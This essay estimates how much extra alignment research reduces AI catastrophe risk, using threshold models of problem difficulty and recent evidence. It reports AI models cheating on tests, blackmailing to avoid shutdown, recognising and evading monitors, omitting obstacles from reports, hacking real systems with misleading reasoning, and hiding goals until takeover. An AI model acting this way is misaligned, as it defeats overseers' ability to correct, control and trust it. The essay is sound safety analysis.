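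Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice). The option for other scenarios had the highest median, 20%, and most of the scenarios people described under it had no public write-up. Some of those may also involve misalignment.

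Respondents' fields seem to have mattered a little. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a summary of the survey, Alexander noticed that policy people worried more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about alignment failures. The two groups' estimates for a given scenario were roughly 10% and 15%. That gap is small compared with the disagreement between individuals, but it suggests that a survey of technical researchers alone would give a higher m.

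The scenario with easy-to-measure goals is also hard to classify. Alexander's example is a police robot, programmed to reduce the crime rate, that makes crimes harder to report. If its developers wanted less crime but accidentally trained it to reduce reports, the robot is misaligned. But if a company orders its AI to maximise profit and wants exactly that, the AI is obedient, and any harm looks more like gradual disempowerment. The average respondent gave this scenario between 15% and 18%, so moving it out of the misalignment group would lower m from about a half to about a third.

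These values are all well below the 80% in the invented example that introduced the formula. If m were 41% to 50% and the other two factors stayed the same, the example's addressable share would fall from 10% to about 5% or 6%, before any correction for later risks.

### Counting each catastrophe once

A common error is to treat all AI risk as misalignment, which amounts to setting m at 100%. For example, Alexander's summary reports that the median respondent gave about a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe, including catastrophes from war and misuse. A few paragraphs later, it restates this as a chance of about 10% that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction". If only half of the risk comes from misalignment, the figure should be nearer 5%, and lower still for extinction alone. Using 10% would then double the estimated value of an alignment researcher.

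Another error is to count the same scenario under two causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many real risks combine several causes, such as misuse that leads to misalignment. Suppose someone assigns a 10% chance to catastrophes involving misaligned AI and a 6% chance to catastrophic wars, but 3 points of each are the same event, a war that a misaligned military system starts. Adding the two gives a total risk of 16% and an m of 63%, but the true total is 13%. Aligned AI would prevent 10 of those 13 points, including the 3 points of war, so m is 77%.

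The same wars can also count towards the share of risk that diplomacy could remove, but the total can include them only once. One reader of the 2021 survey matched each scenario to a field of research and calculated that work on cooperation was only half as important as work on alignment. Carlier and colleagues doubted that the survey answers could support this conclusion, partly because scenarios and fields don't match one to one. Better cooperation, for instance, could make both war and misalignment less likely.

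Arranging the scenarios as a tree makes double counting harder. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tool that divides the risk into mutually exclusive branches. Users enter their own probabilities, and the tool calculates the total and how sensitive it is to each input. The default branches separate one dangerous AI from several, and systems that expect the harm they cause from those that don't, so users still have to decide which branches belong in m. While building the tree, Herrington and the tool's other developers began to take seriously a scenario they had hardly considered before, in which a powerful and otherwise aligned AI causes a catastrophe by mistake. This scenario falls outside m because the AI has the goals it was meant to have, even though no human intended any harm.

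## Turning uncertainty about difficulty into a chance of success

The solution chance, s, depends on how much research alignment requires, and nobody knows that even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, suggested a way to turn this kind of ignorance into a probability. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had in mind problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor. (Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone can work out roughly what it would cost.)

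### The threshold model

The model gives each problem a difficulty, D, measured in dollars or working hours. People have no solution until total effort reaches D, at which point they have a complete one.

Suppose someone thinks that D lies somewhere between x and y, and has no reason to favour any part of that range on a logarithmic scale. D is then as likely to fall between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $100 billion and $200 billion. The chance that an effort of z is enough equals the fraction of the range that z covers, measured in logarithms:

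chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve, 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), is the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem, as judged before anyone starts. If people have already spent z and failed, D must be larger than z. The chance of such a failure was ln(y/z) / ln(y/x), and dividing the slope by it gives

chance of success from one more unit, after z has failed = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

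If spending $5 billion has not solved the problem and D could be as high as $1 trillion, the next $100 million has about a 0.4% chance of solving it.

Using a range gives very different answers from using a best guess. When D is spread this way between $1 billion and $1 trillion, its median is about $32 billion and its mean is about $145 billion. If a donor could raise total spending from $5 billion to $50 billion, treating the median as the true difficulty would imply that the money is certain to solve the problem, while using the mean would imply that it is certain to fail. Fin Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, worried that people who rely on a single figure overestimate their chance of making the difference. Cotton-Barratt replied that they can also underestimate it, because a pessimistic best guess ignores the possibility that the problem is easier than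 it looks.

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for people who are so unsure of D that they would put at most about a 30% chance on it falling in any tenfold range, such as $10 billion to $100 billion. Spreading D from $1 billion to $1 trillion gives each tenfold range a one-in-three chance, which is over that limit, so the spread is a little too narrow.

### Why returns may be logarithmic

Between x and y, every doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. Jurkovic assumed these logarithmic returns, but here they follow from ignorance about D, not from any fact about how research progresses. Someone looking back would see no progress and then a sudden solution.

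A research field with many separate problems could also have logarithmic returns in a more literal sense. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each doubling of total effort produces about the same amount of benefit.

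The result doesn't depend much on the order in which researchers choose problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra effort would fall to a fifth when total effort grows from 200 units to 1,000. In the simulation, it fell to about a quarter.

Some evidence from real fields supports this pattern. *The law of logarithmic returns*, also by Cotton-Barratt, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources they use grow exponentially. This would happen if each doubling of resources produced the same amount of progress. New drug approvals in the United States have also stayed roughly steady despite exponentially growing spending, though there may be other reasons for that.

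The pattern is less reliable in young fields such as alignment. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. Under a square-root rule, ten times as many people produce about three times as many first-rate contributors. If alignment research is still at that stage, its returns are diminishing more slowly than they would under a logarithmic rule. But counting contributors is a rough way to measure progress, and it is weak evidence of whether the field will solve its central problem.

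### Judging s in the worlds that need help

The solution chance covers only worlds where alignment would otherwise fail. To calculate it, let z be everything people will spend on alignment before the deadline without the extra research, and Z the total with it. Alignment would otherwise fail where D is larger than z, and the extra research succeeds in those worlds where D is also no larger than Z:

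s = ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose again that D lies between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and that $5 billion is spent by default and $50 billion with the extra effort. Out of every 100 worlds, $5 billion is enough in about 23 and $50 billion in about 57, so the extra money turns failure into success in about 33 (not 34, because of rounding). Since s excludes the 23 worlds where $5 billion is enough, it is 33 out of 77, or 43%. The formula gives the same answer, ln 10 / ln 200 ≈ 43%.

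In the 77 worlds where the default effort fails, the median difficulty is $71 billion, which is more than even the larger budget. The median across all 100 worlds is $32 billion.

The usual error is to use 57%, the chance of solving alignment if we spend $50 billion, as s. This credits the extra research with the 23 worlds in 100 that were safe anyway. Suppose that every world without a solution ends in catastrophe, so that today's risk from misalignment is 77%. The extra research removes 33 points of it. Multiplying 77% by 57% gives 43 points, which is 10 too many. Multiplying 77% by 33% gives 26 points, which is too few because the 77% already leaves out the worlds that the default effort saves.

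The error gets worse when the extra effort is small compared with what people would do anyway. If default spending were $50 billion and the extra research doubled it, the unconditional chance of success would be 67%, but s would be only 23%. Using the 67% would overstate the value of the research almost threefold.

So far the example assumes that $1 trillion would certainly be enough. But some problems have no solution at any price, and Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* includes a separate factor for this, with the perpetual motion machine as an example. If there is a 20% chance that alignment has no solution, the default effort succeeds in about 19 worlds out of 100, and the extra money leads to success in about 27 of the other 81. This lowers s from 43% to 33%. The drop is slightly more than a fifth, which would give 35%, because the chance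 that no solution exists rises from 20% to about 25% once the default effort has failed.

The threshold model also simplifies the calculation for one more researcher. The formula for the marginal effect, p × f / (N × ln(N\*/N)), depends on the size of the enlarged field, N\*. Suppose that total effort is proportional to the number of people, and let Y be the field size that would be certain to succeed. Then s is ln(N\*/N) / ln(Y/N), and substituting it into the formula makes N\* cancel out:

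effect of one more person = p × m × u / (N × ln(Y/N))

Someone who accepts the model therefore needs to set an upper limit for the difficulty, rather than imagine a field of 100,000 people. Even a large mistake in this limit has a modest effect, as with Jurkovic's ideal workforce.

The formula for s can also reveal hidden assumptions. In the invented example that introduced the three factors, s was 25% for a field that grows 286-fold. Assuming a solution is certain to exist and extra people are as productive as current ones, s is that low only if alignment might take nearly 7 billion times the default effort. A more reasonable explanation for 25% is a large chance that no amount of research would work in time.

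### Where the model breaks down

The even spread is a poor fit when people know something about the minimum cost. When COVID appeared and nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine, doubling a budget of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither amount could get a vaccine to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have mattered a great deal. Someone who thinks only a large organisation of the right people could solve alignment similarly believes that the minimum cost is high. If D can't be below $20 billion, raising spending from $5 billion to $20 billion achieves nothing, and raising it to $50 billion gives an s of 23%.

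A problem may also have a known solution that is slow but reliable. If people are sure that 100,000 units of tedious work would solve it, and are unsure only whether a shortcut exists, much of their probability for the amount of work required falls at 100,000 units. Effort that stops just short of that amount is then worth far less than effort that reaches it.

People who don't want to name an upper limit can use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no maximum. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an early use of it by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. They were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained before AGI. After an effort of z has failed, the chance of success from one more unit is α/z, where α is a number that controls how thick the tail is. Growth from z to Z then succeeds with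 probability

1 − (z/Z)^α

An α of 0.19 gives the next dollar the same chance of success as in the example with $5 billion and $1 trillion, but a tenfold increase in spending succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 43% in that example. When D has a fixed upper limit, each failure narrows the range of values D could have, so the next doubling is more likely to succeed. Under the Pareto distribution, each doubling has a 12% chance of success, however many have already failed.

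The main difficulty is choosing α. For the same tenfold increase, s is 21% if α is 0.1 and 68% if α is 0.5. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to estimate an upper limit. The Pareto distribution also implies that a solution could come at any minute, which is hard to believe about a problem that is clearly far from solved.

People can update on failure only if they can recognise success, which is particularly hard in alignment. A system that hides its goals can look just like one that has the right goals, so researchers may think they have a solution when they don't, or have one and be unable to tell. To account for this, D can include the effort needed to show that the solution works. This raises the difficulty, perhaps by a lot, but it means that solutions no developer would have grounds to trust don't count towards s.

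Research may also reduce the risk gradually, without a threshold. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of losing control. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a version of the model with a baseline chance of 25%, it falls to 14%.

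These reductions are 32% and 44% of the risk, although the extra safety research roughly halves the accumulated danger in both versions. The share is smaller when the risk is high because a company that avoids one disaster is then more likely to run into another. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimated probabilities. They are close to the 43% in the threshold example only by coincidence. Still, someone who finds thresholds implausible can use a proportional reduction of this kind in place of s.

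### A 2026 model with a 12% chance of success

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, used the same range of costs but found a much lower chance of success. Dickens compared two options for a donor who cares about animals, which were funding work to make superintelligent AI good for animals and funding work on the general problem of getting such an AI to pursue any goal without killing everyone. The model puts the cost of solving the general problem between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it exceeds about $32 billion, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. A linked model estimates how much people will invest in alignment, and the chance that this investment exceeds the cost is 12%.

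Spending a fixed sum of about $5 billion would give the same 12% chance of success. If the probability is spread evenly on a log scale within each half of the range, $5 billion covers about 47% of the lower half (ln 5 / ln 31.6). That half holds the remaining 25% of the probability, and 47% of 25% is about 12%.

The 12% is the chance that the effort people will make anyway is enough. Using it as s would be a mistake, because s applies to the other 88% of worlds. With this distribution, and spending that rises from $5 billion to $50 billion, s is 26%. The table compares this result with the earlier versions of the example.

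| Out of 100 worlds (rounded) | Even spread | Even spread, 20% chance of no solution | Dickens's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion is enough | 23 | 19 | 12 |
| Only the extra money solves it | 33 | 27 | 23 |
| Still unsolved at $50 billion | 43 | 55 | 65 |
| Unconditional chance with $50 billion | 57% | 45% | 35% |
| Solution chance, s | 43% | 33% | 26% |

Dickens's distribution puts about half of the total probability on each tenfold step above $32 billion. Ignorance alone can't justify this claim, which is much more confident about difficulty than Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit allows, so it needs evidence that alignment is hard.

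Dickens doesn't present the figure as precise. The parameter values are personal judgments. The cost of solving alignment cancels out of the comparison with work on animals, so an error in that cost wouldn't change the conclusion. The model treats all alignment work as one thing, although some approaches may be far more promising than others. It also treats its inputs as independent, although several of them come from Dickens's belief that the main current approaches are unlikely to succeed.

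Dickens would put the chance of success a bit higher, at perhaps 20%, but did not adjust the inputs to match. With the same spread of costs, a 20% chance corresponds to default spending of about $16 billion, three times as much as before. A tenfold increase from there would reach well into the range where the cost most likely falls, so s would be 50% instead of 26%.

Part of this pessimism is about how AI companies behave. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), Dickens says that AI capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety, and that if anyone solves alignment under these conditions, it will be because we got lucky. In the threshold model, getting lucky means that D is near the bottom of its range. In a reply to a reader, Dickens guesses an 80% chance of human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current techniques,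 but can also imagine a risk below 25% if companies take the problem seriously and invest accordingly, even while still racing.

Going from 80% to 25% would remove more than two thirds of the risk, while a tenfold increase in spending removes 26% under Dickens's own distribution. But these two worlds differ in more than their research budgets. Companies in the safer one would also be more careful about what they build and release, and s should not include the risk that their extra care removes.

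## Judging how hard alignment is

The range from $1 billion to $1 trillion was only an example, and choosing a real one means judging how hard alignment is. Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety sorted the possibilities into three scenarios:

- Optimistic: existing methods, such as training models on human feedback, are largely enough.
- Intermediate: a catastrophe is plausible, and preventing it takes a large scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed.
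- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic didn't choose between them. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, and much of the current debate is about that possibility. Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, later presented the same idea as a scale of difficulty. Building the steam engine is towards the easy end, followed by the Apollo programme and then P versus NP, a computer science problem that has been unsolved for half a century.

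Extra research matters mainly in the intermediate scenario. In an optimistic world developers succeed without it, and in a pessimistic world it fails too.

### The case that effort is enough

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He begins with the period when developers had started to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception, and most models trained this way would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. These early results made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo about them in 2025.

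Measured alignment then improved. Anthropic's best overall measure is automated auditing, which the company considers very imperfect. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to elicit bad behaviour from that model. A separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was more aligned still. The team used fairly ordinary remedies for blackmail and similar behaviour, adding some example responses, practice scenarios and artificial data about which behaviour to reward. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and remained there when Leike wrote in January 2026.

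The models may have learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to do so, and removed it. The final model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. If it had behaved well only because it knew it was being tested, we would expect it to have behaved worse. Leike concludes that test recognition has some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress.

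Developers also have commercial reasons to fix failures like these, because customers notice when a model fakes its test results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend, in which more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but adds that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes.

Leike doesn't expect current methods to align a superintelligence, and calls that problem unsolved. The plan is to build a model that does alignment research as well as human researchers and that they can trust to do it. This should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, because the researchers can read and understand what the model does in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

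Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also expects more effort to reduce the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks existential risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. This supports a high estimate of the chance that research can solve alignment, though some of the reduction in risk would come from the coordination.

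### Why success so far may not carry over

Evan Hubinger works at the same company and agrees about current models. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want. But Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that this success is weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

Researchers fix today's failures by reading a transcript, seeing what went wrong, changing the training and checking again. This works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. Once a system's actions are too complex for them to follow, they can't be sure what to correct or whether the correction worked. In late 2025, Hubinger thought models had not reached that point. In his view, people needed help with long transcripts because there was so much to read, but they could understand everything in them.

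The misaligned behaviour researchers had found was also easy to detect. Models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, misbehaved openly and fell for staged scenarios. Hubinger expects detection to become harder as models improve, partly because they can imitate different characters. A weak model playing a misaligned AI is best at imitating science fiction villains, who do conspicuous things like blackmail. A stronger model can act as it thinks a real misaligned superintelligence would, and that character would be much better at hiding.

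Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards a model for seeking money and influence, and enough of it may produce a system with stable long-term goals. If those goals differ from the developers', the system has a reason to behave well during training so that its goals survive. Training then has no bad behavior to correct, so the goals can remain arbitrarily bad. Hubinger thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training, so its dangers had not had a chance to appear.

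In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability of three ways that training could produce a catastrophic problem: 5% to 10% for learning to predict text, the first stage of training; 10% to 15% for accidentally selecting a misaligned character; and 20% to 25% for training on long tasks. By late 2025, Hubinger had lowered the estimate for text prediction to between 1% and 5%, but gave no new figures for the others. If the others stayed the same, the sum of the midpoints fell from 42.5% to 38%, or by about a tenth, though adding them is rough because more than one problem could occur. The total changed so little in nearly two years of mostly good news because the news mainly concerned the danger Hubinger had thought least likely.

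One could object that no amount of good news could count against this reasoning, because any problem researchers solve can be called the easy part. Many pessimists before 2020 also expected advanced AI to be a ruthless optimiser, and today's models are much more humanlike, which should count as some evidence against their pessimism. But Hubinger does propose a way to get evidence about the hard part. Researchers can deliberately build a model with a known misalignment, then check whether a method detects or removes it without using that knowledge. Hubinger thinks these experiments can now begin to cover training on long tasks. Success there would be better evidence about the hard part than another improvement in audit scores.

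Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, is more worried about methods already in use. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November 2026, he argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. This is compatible with Leike's result on blackmail, because developers can remove a behaviour they know how to provoke without removing the motive for cheating where they aren't looking.

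### Incidents and tests in 2026

Both sides can cite events from 2026 as evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released models, as is normal in such tests.

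Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, so the company expanded it to about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model never had a chance to attack a real system.

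One transcript particularly weakens the optimistic case. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it wasn't and its actions were consistent with knowing that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Its written reasoning would have misled researchers who relied on it to learn what the model knew.

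The models were trying to solve the exercise they had been set throughout, so the incidents don't show the hidden long-term goals that Hubinger fears. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). Anthropic had described both problems before and had good reason to fix them, but they persisted, which suggests that the simple remedies Leike describes work better on some problems than on others.

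In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews reports of such tests, thinks similar scores mean alignment has got worse, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

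That inference may be too strong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about what a test checks for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave best when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still help rank models, even if the scores are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave.

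Anthropic's published ratings of the risk from its own models have risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by its models "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" by August 2026. In September, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The ratings cover present models, so they don't show which of the 2023 scenarios the company now thinks most likely. Leike has become more optimistic over the same period, and Hubinger's view in late 2025 was still close to the one Olah's graph gave for Anthropic.

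To support the August rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment would do little harm in expectation, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any misalignment. The company acknowledges as a limitation that its models may be better at acting covertly, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

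In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Nikola Jurkovic's model of career value produced the 50 microdooms. He and his coauthors agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in Anthropic's internal version of the report that were missing from the public one also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly brief and relied solely on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed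 the review, but made no redactions.

For an estimate of s, the reason for the low risk rating matters more than the rating. If good training were keeping the risk low, that would be some evidence that training might keep working. If the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safety will disappear as they become more capable, whether or not alignment is solvable.

### Whether AI can do the research

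Leike's plan depends on AI doing much of the work. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the Anthropic team's research code, running standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, the tools make each person 1.33 times as productive. If it takes 90 people with the tools to match 100 without them, each person is 1.11 times as productive.

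Progress on capabilities has sped up more than that. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes findings that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Alignment research may not have sped up as much, because its results are often harder to check.

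The best measurement of AI's research skill comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark whose results are easy to check. It tests how well models choose experiments and learn from them. The model proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out and reports back. The model has 40 hours of computing time on a single chip to get the best score it can. There are eight tasks, including preparing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Of the 24 human experts who took part, at least two attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

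Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

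Every task gives the researcher a quick and reliable score. To test how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, and the efficiency of the much weaker Opus 4.5 also fell by more than half. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score visible, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the models. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that AI speeds up work less when nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

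Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In ordinary AI development, someone who believes a false result usually finds out when the product disappoints, but a false result about whether a system is safe might come to light only when the system causes harm.

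Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions to the benchmark, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this isn't a clear weakness of the models compared with people.

Judgement about which safety research is worth doing is harder to score. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals, using the preferences of experienced safety researchers as the right answers. Other researchers agree with those answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest effort, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own first impressions agreed only 53% of the time, and agreement improved after they discussed their scores and kept the confident ones. A developer trying to train better judgement into a model would therefore have very noisy examples to use.

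Leike worked for much of 2025 on tasks without clear answers and admits to little progress, but thinks automated research can succeed without such tasks. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas. When they train a strong model with weak supervision, for example, they can calculate how much of the gap to full supervision their method closes. In other areas, models could try many ideas and repeat the interesting results until people trust them. Leike adds that decisions requiring judgement take up a very small fraction of researchers' time.

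How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on the share of research time spent on easily checked work. Suppose AI makes that work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If researchers spend nine tenths of their time on checkable work, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. If they spend only half, it goes 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed.

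A reader of Leike's essay doubted that the two sorts of work can be separated. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which results are interesting enough to report, so every stage of the project requires judgement. Human science survives bad judgement because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and repeating an experiment wouldn't reveal it. Using models from rival companies would help somewhat, to the extent that their mistakes differ.

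Hubinger supports automating the research but gives reasons not to rely on it. The automated researcher must itself be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who haven't worked on those problems also won't know what to ask for or how well the AI is doing. And the AI may need more time than a race between developers allows.

AI's effect on s depends on whether it multiplies human effort or replaces it. In the earlier example, difficulty was spread evenly up to $1 trillion, and raising spending from $5 billion to $50 billion gave a solution chance of 43%. If AI made every dollar ten times as productive, s would rise to 77%, but the extra money would still save only 33 worlds in 100, because automation would already have saved many of the others. If AI instead added the equivalent of $45 billion of research however much people spent, total research would be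 worth $50 billion without the extra money and $95 billion with it. Then s would be 21%, and the extra money would save only 9 worlds in 100.

### How the evidence should change s

Good news about alignment can lower the risk without raising s. Suppose that developers always succeed in optimistic worlds, always fail in pessimistic worlds, and in intermediate worlds fail without extra research but succeed half of the time with it. The weights in the table are invented.

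| Out of 100 worlds | Starting weights | Half of the harder worlds prove easy | Half of the pessimistic worlds prove intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Intermediate | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Pessimistic | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Fail without extra research | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Extra research saves | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Solution chance, s | 33% | 33% | 42% |

Better audit scores and the near disappearance of blackmail are mostly evidence that we are in an optimistic world. They should lower the estimate of today's risk, and therefore the estimated value of adding one more researcher, but they give little reason to change s.

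The hacking incidents should have roughly the opposite effect. They make it less likely that current methods are enough, which raises the estimated risk. But they are weak evidence about whether much more research would fix the problem, since Anthropic found these failures by reading transcripts and can study them. METR's review should mainly make people trust the reassuring evidence less, so anyone who lowered their risk estimate because of that evidence should raise it part of the way back.

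Evidence about whether people can oversee systems they don't understand affects s most directly. If researchers could reliably find planted flaws without knowing where to look, intermediate worlds would become more likely than pessimistic ones, and s should rise. The lack of progress on tasks without clear answers is a reason to lower s, though one year of disappointing results is weak evidence. TasteVal is a reason to raise s for the parts of alignment that have a good score to aim at. For the rest, a modest increase is easier to defend, given what happened when the score was hidden.

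Leike and Hubinger may therefore be closer on s than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagree mostly about how much comfort to take from current models, and Hubinger is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Under the table's assumptions, s is 40% if intermediate worlds are four times as likely as pessimistic ones, and 10% if that ratio is reversed. The probability of optimistic worlds doesn't affect either figure, and both assume that the extra research has time to finish.

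## Judging whether the research can finish in time

Extra research helps only if it finishes before someone builds a system that could take over. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His warning is compatible with research catching up if companies slow down. MIRI is more pessimistic, arguing that research can't succeed unless the world first stops building more capable AI. Anyone who agrees with MIRI should set s close to zero in worlds without a slowdown, but they still have to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

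### The argument for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* is a shorter version. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including science and war. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

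The argument starts from the fact that a weak system has no real chance to seize power, so its good behaviour in tests reveals little about what it would do if it had one. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would do best to behave well until it could take over. Alignment therefore has to work on the first system able to do so, because people might not survive a failure long enough to correct it.

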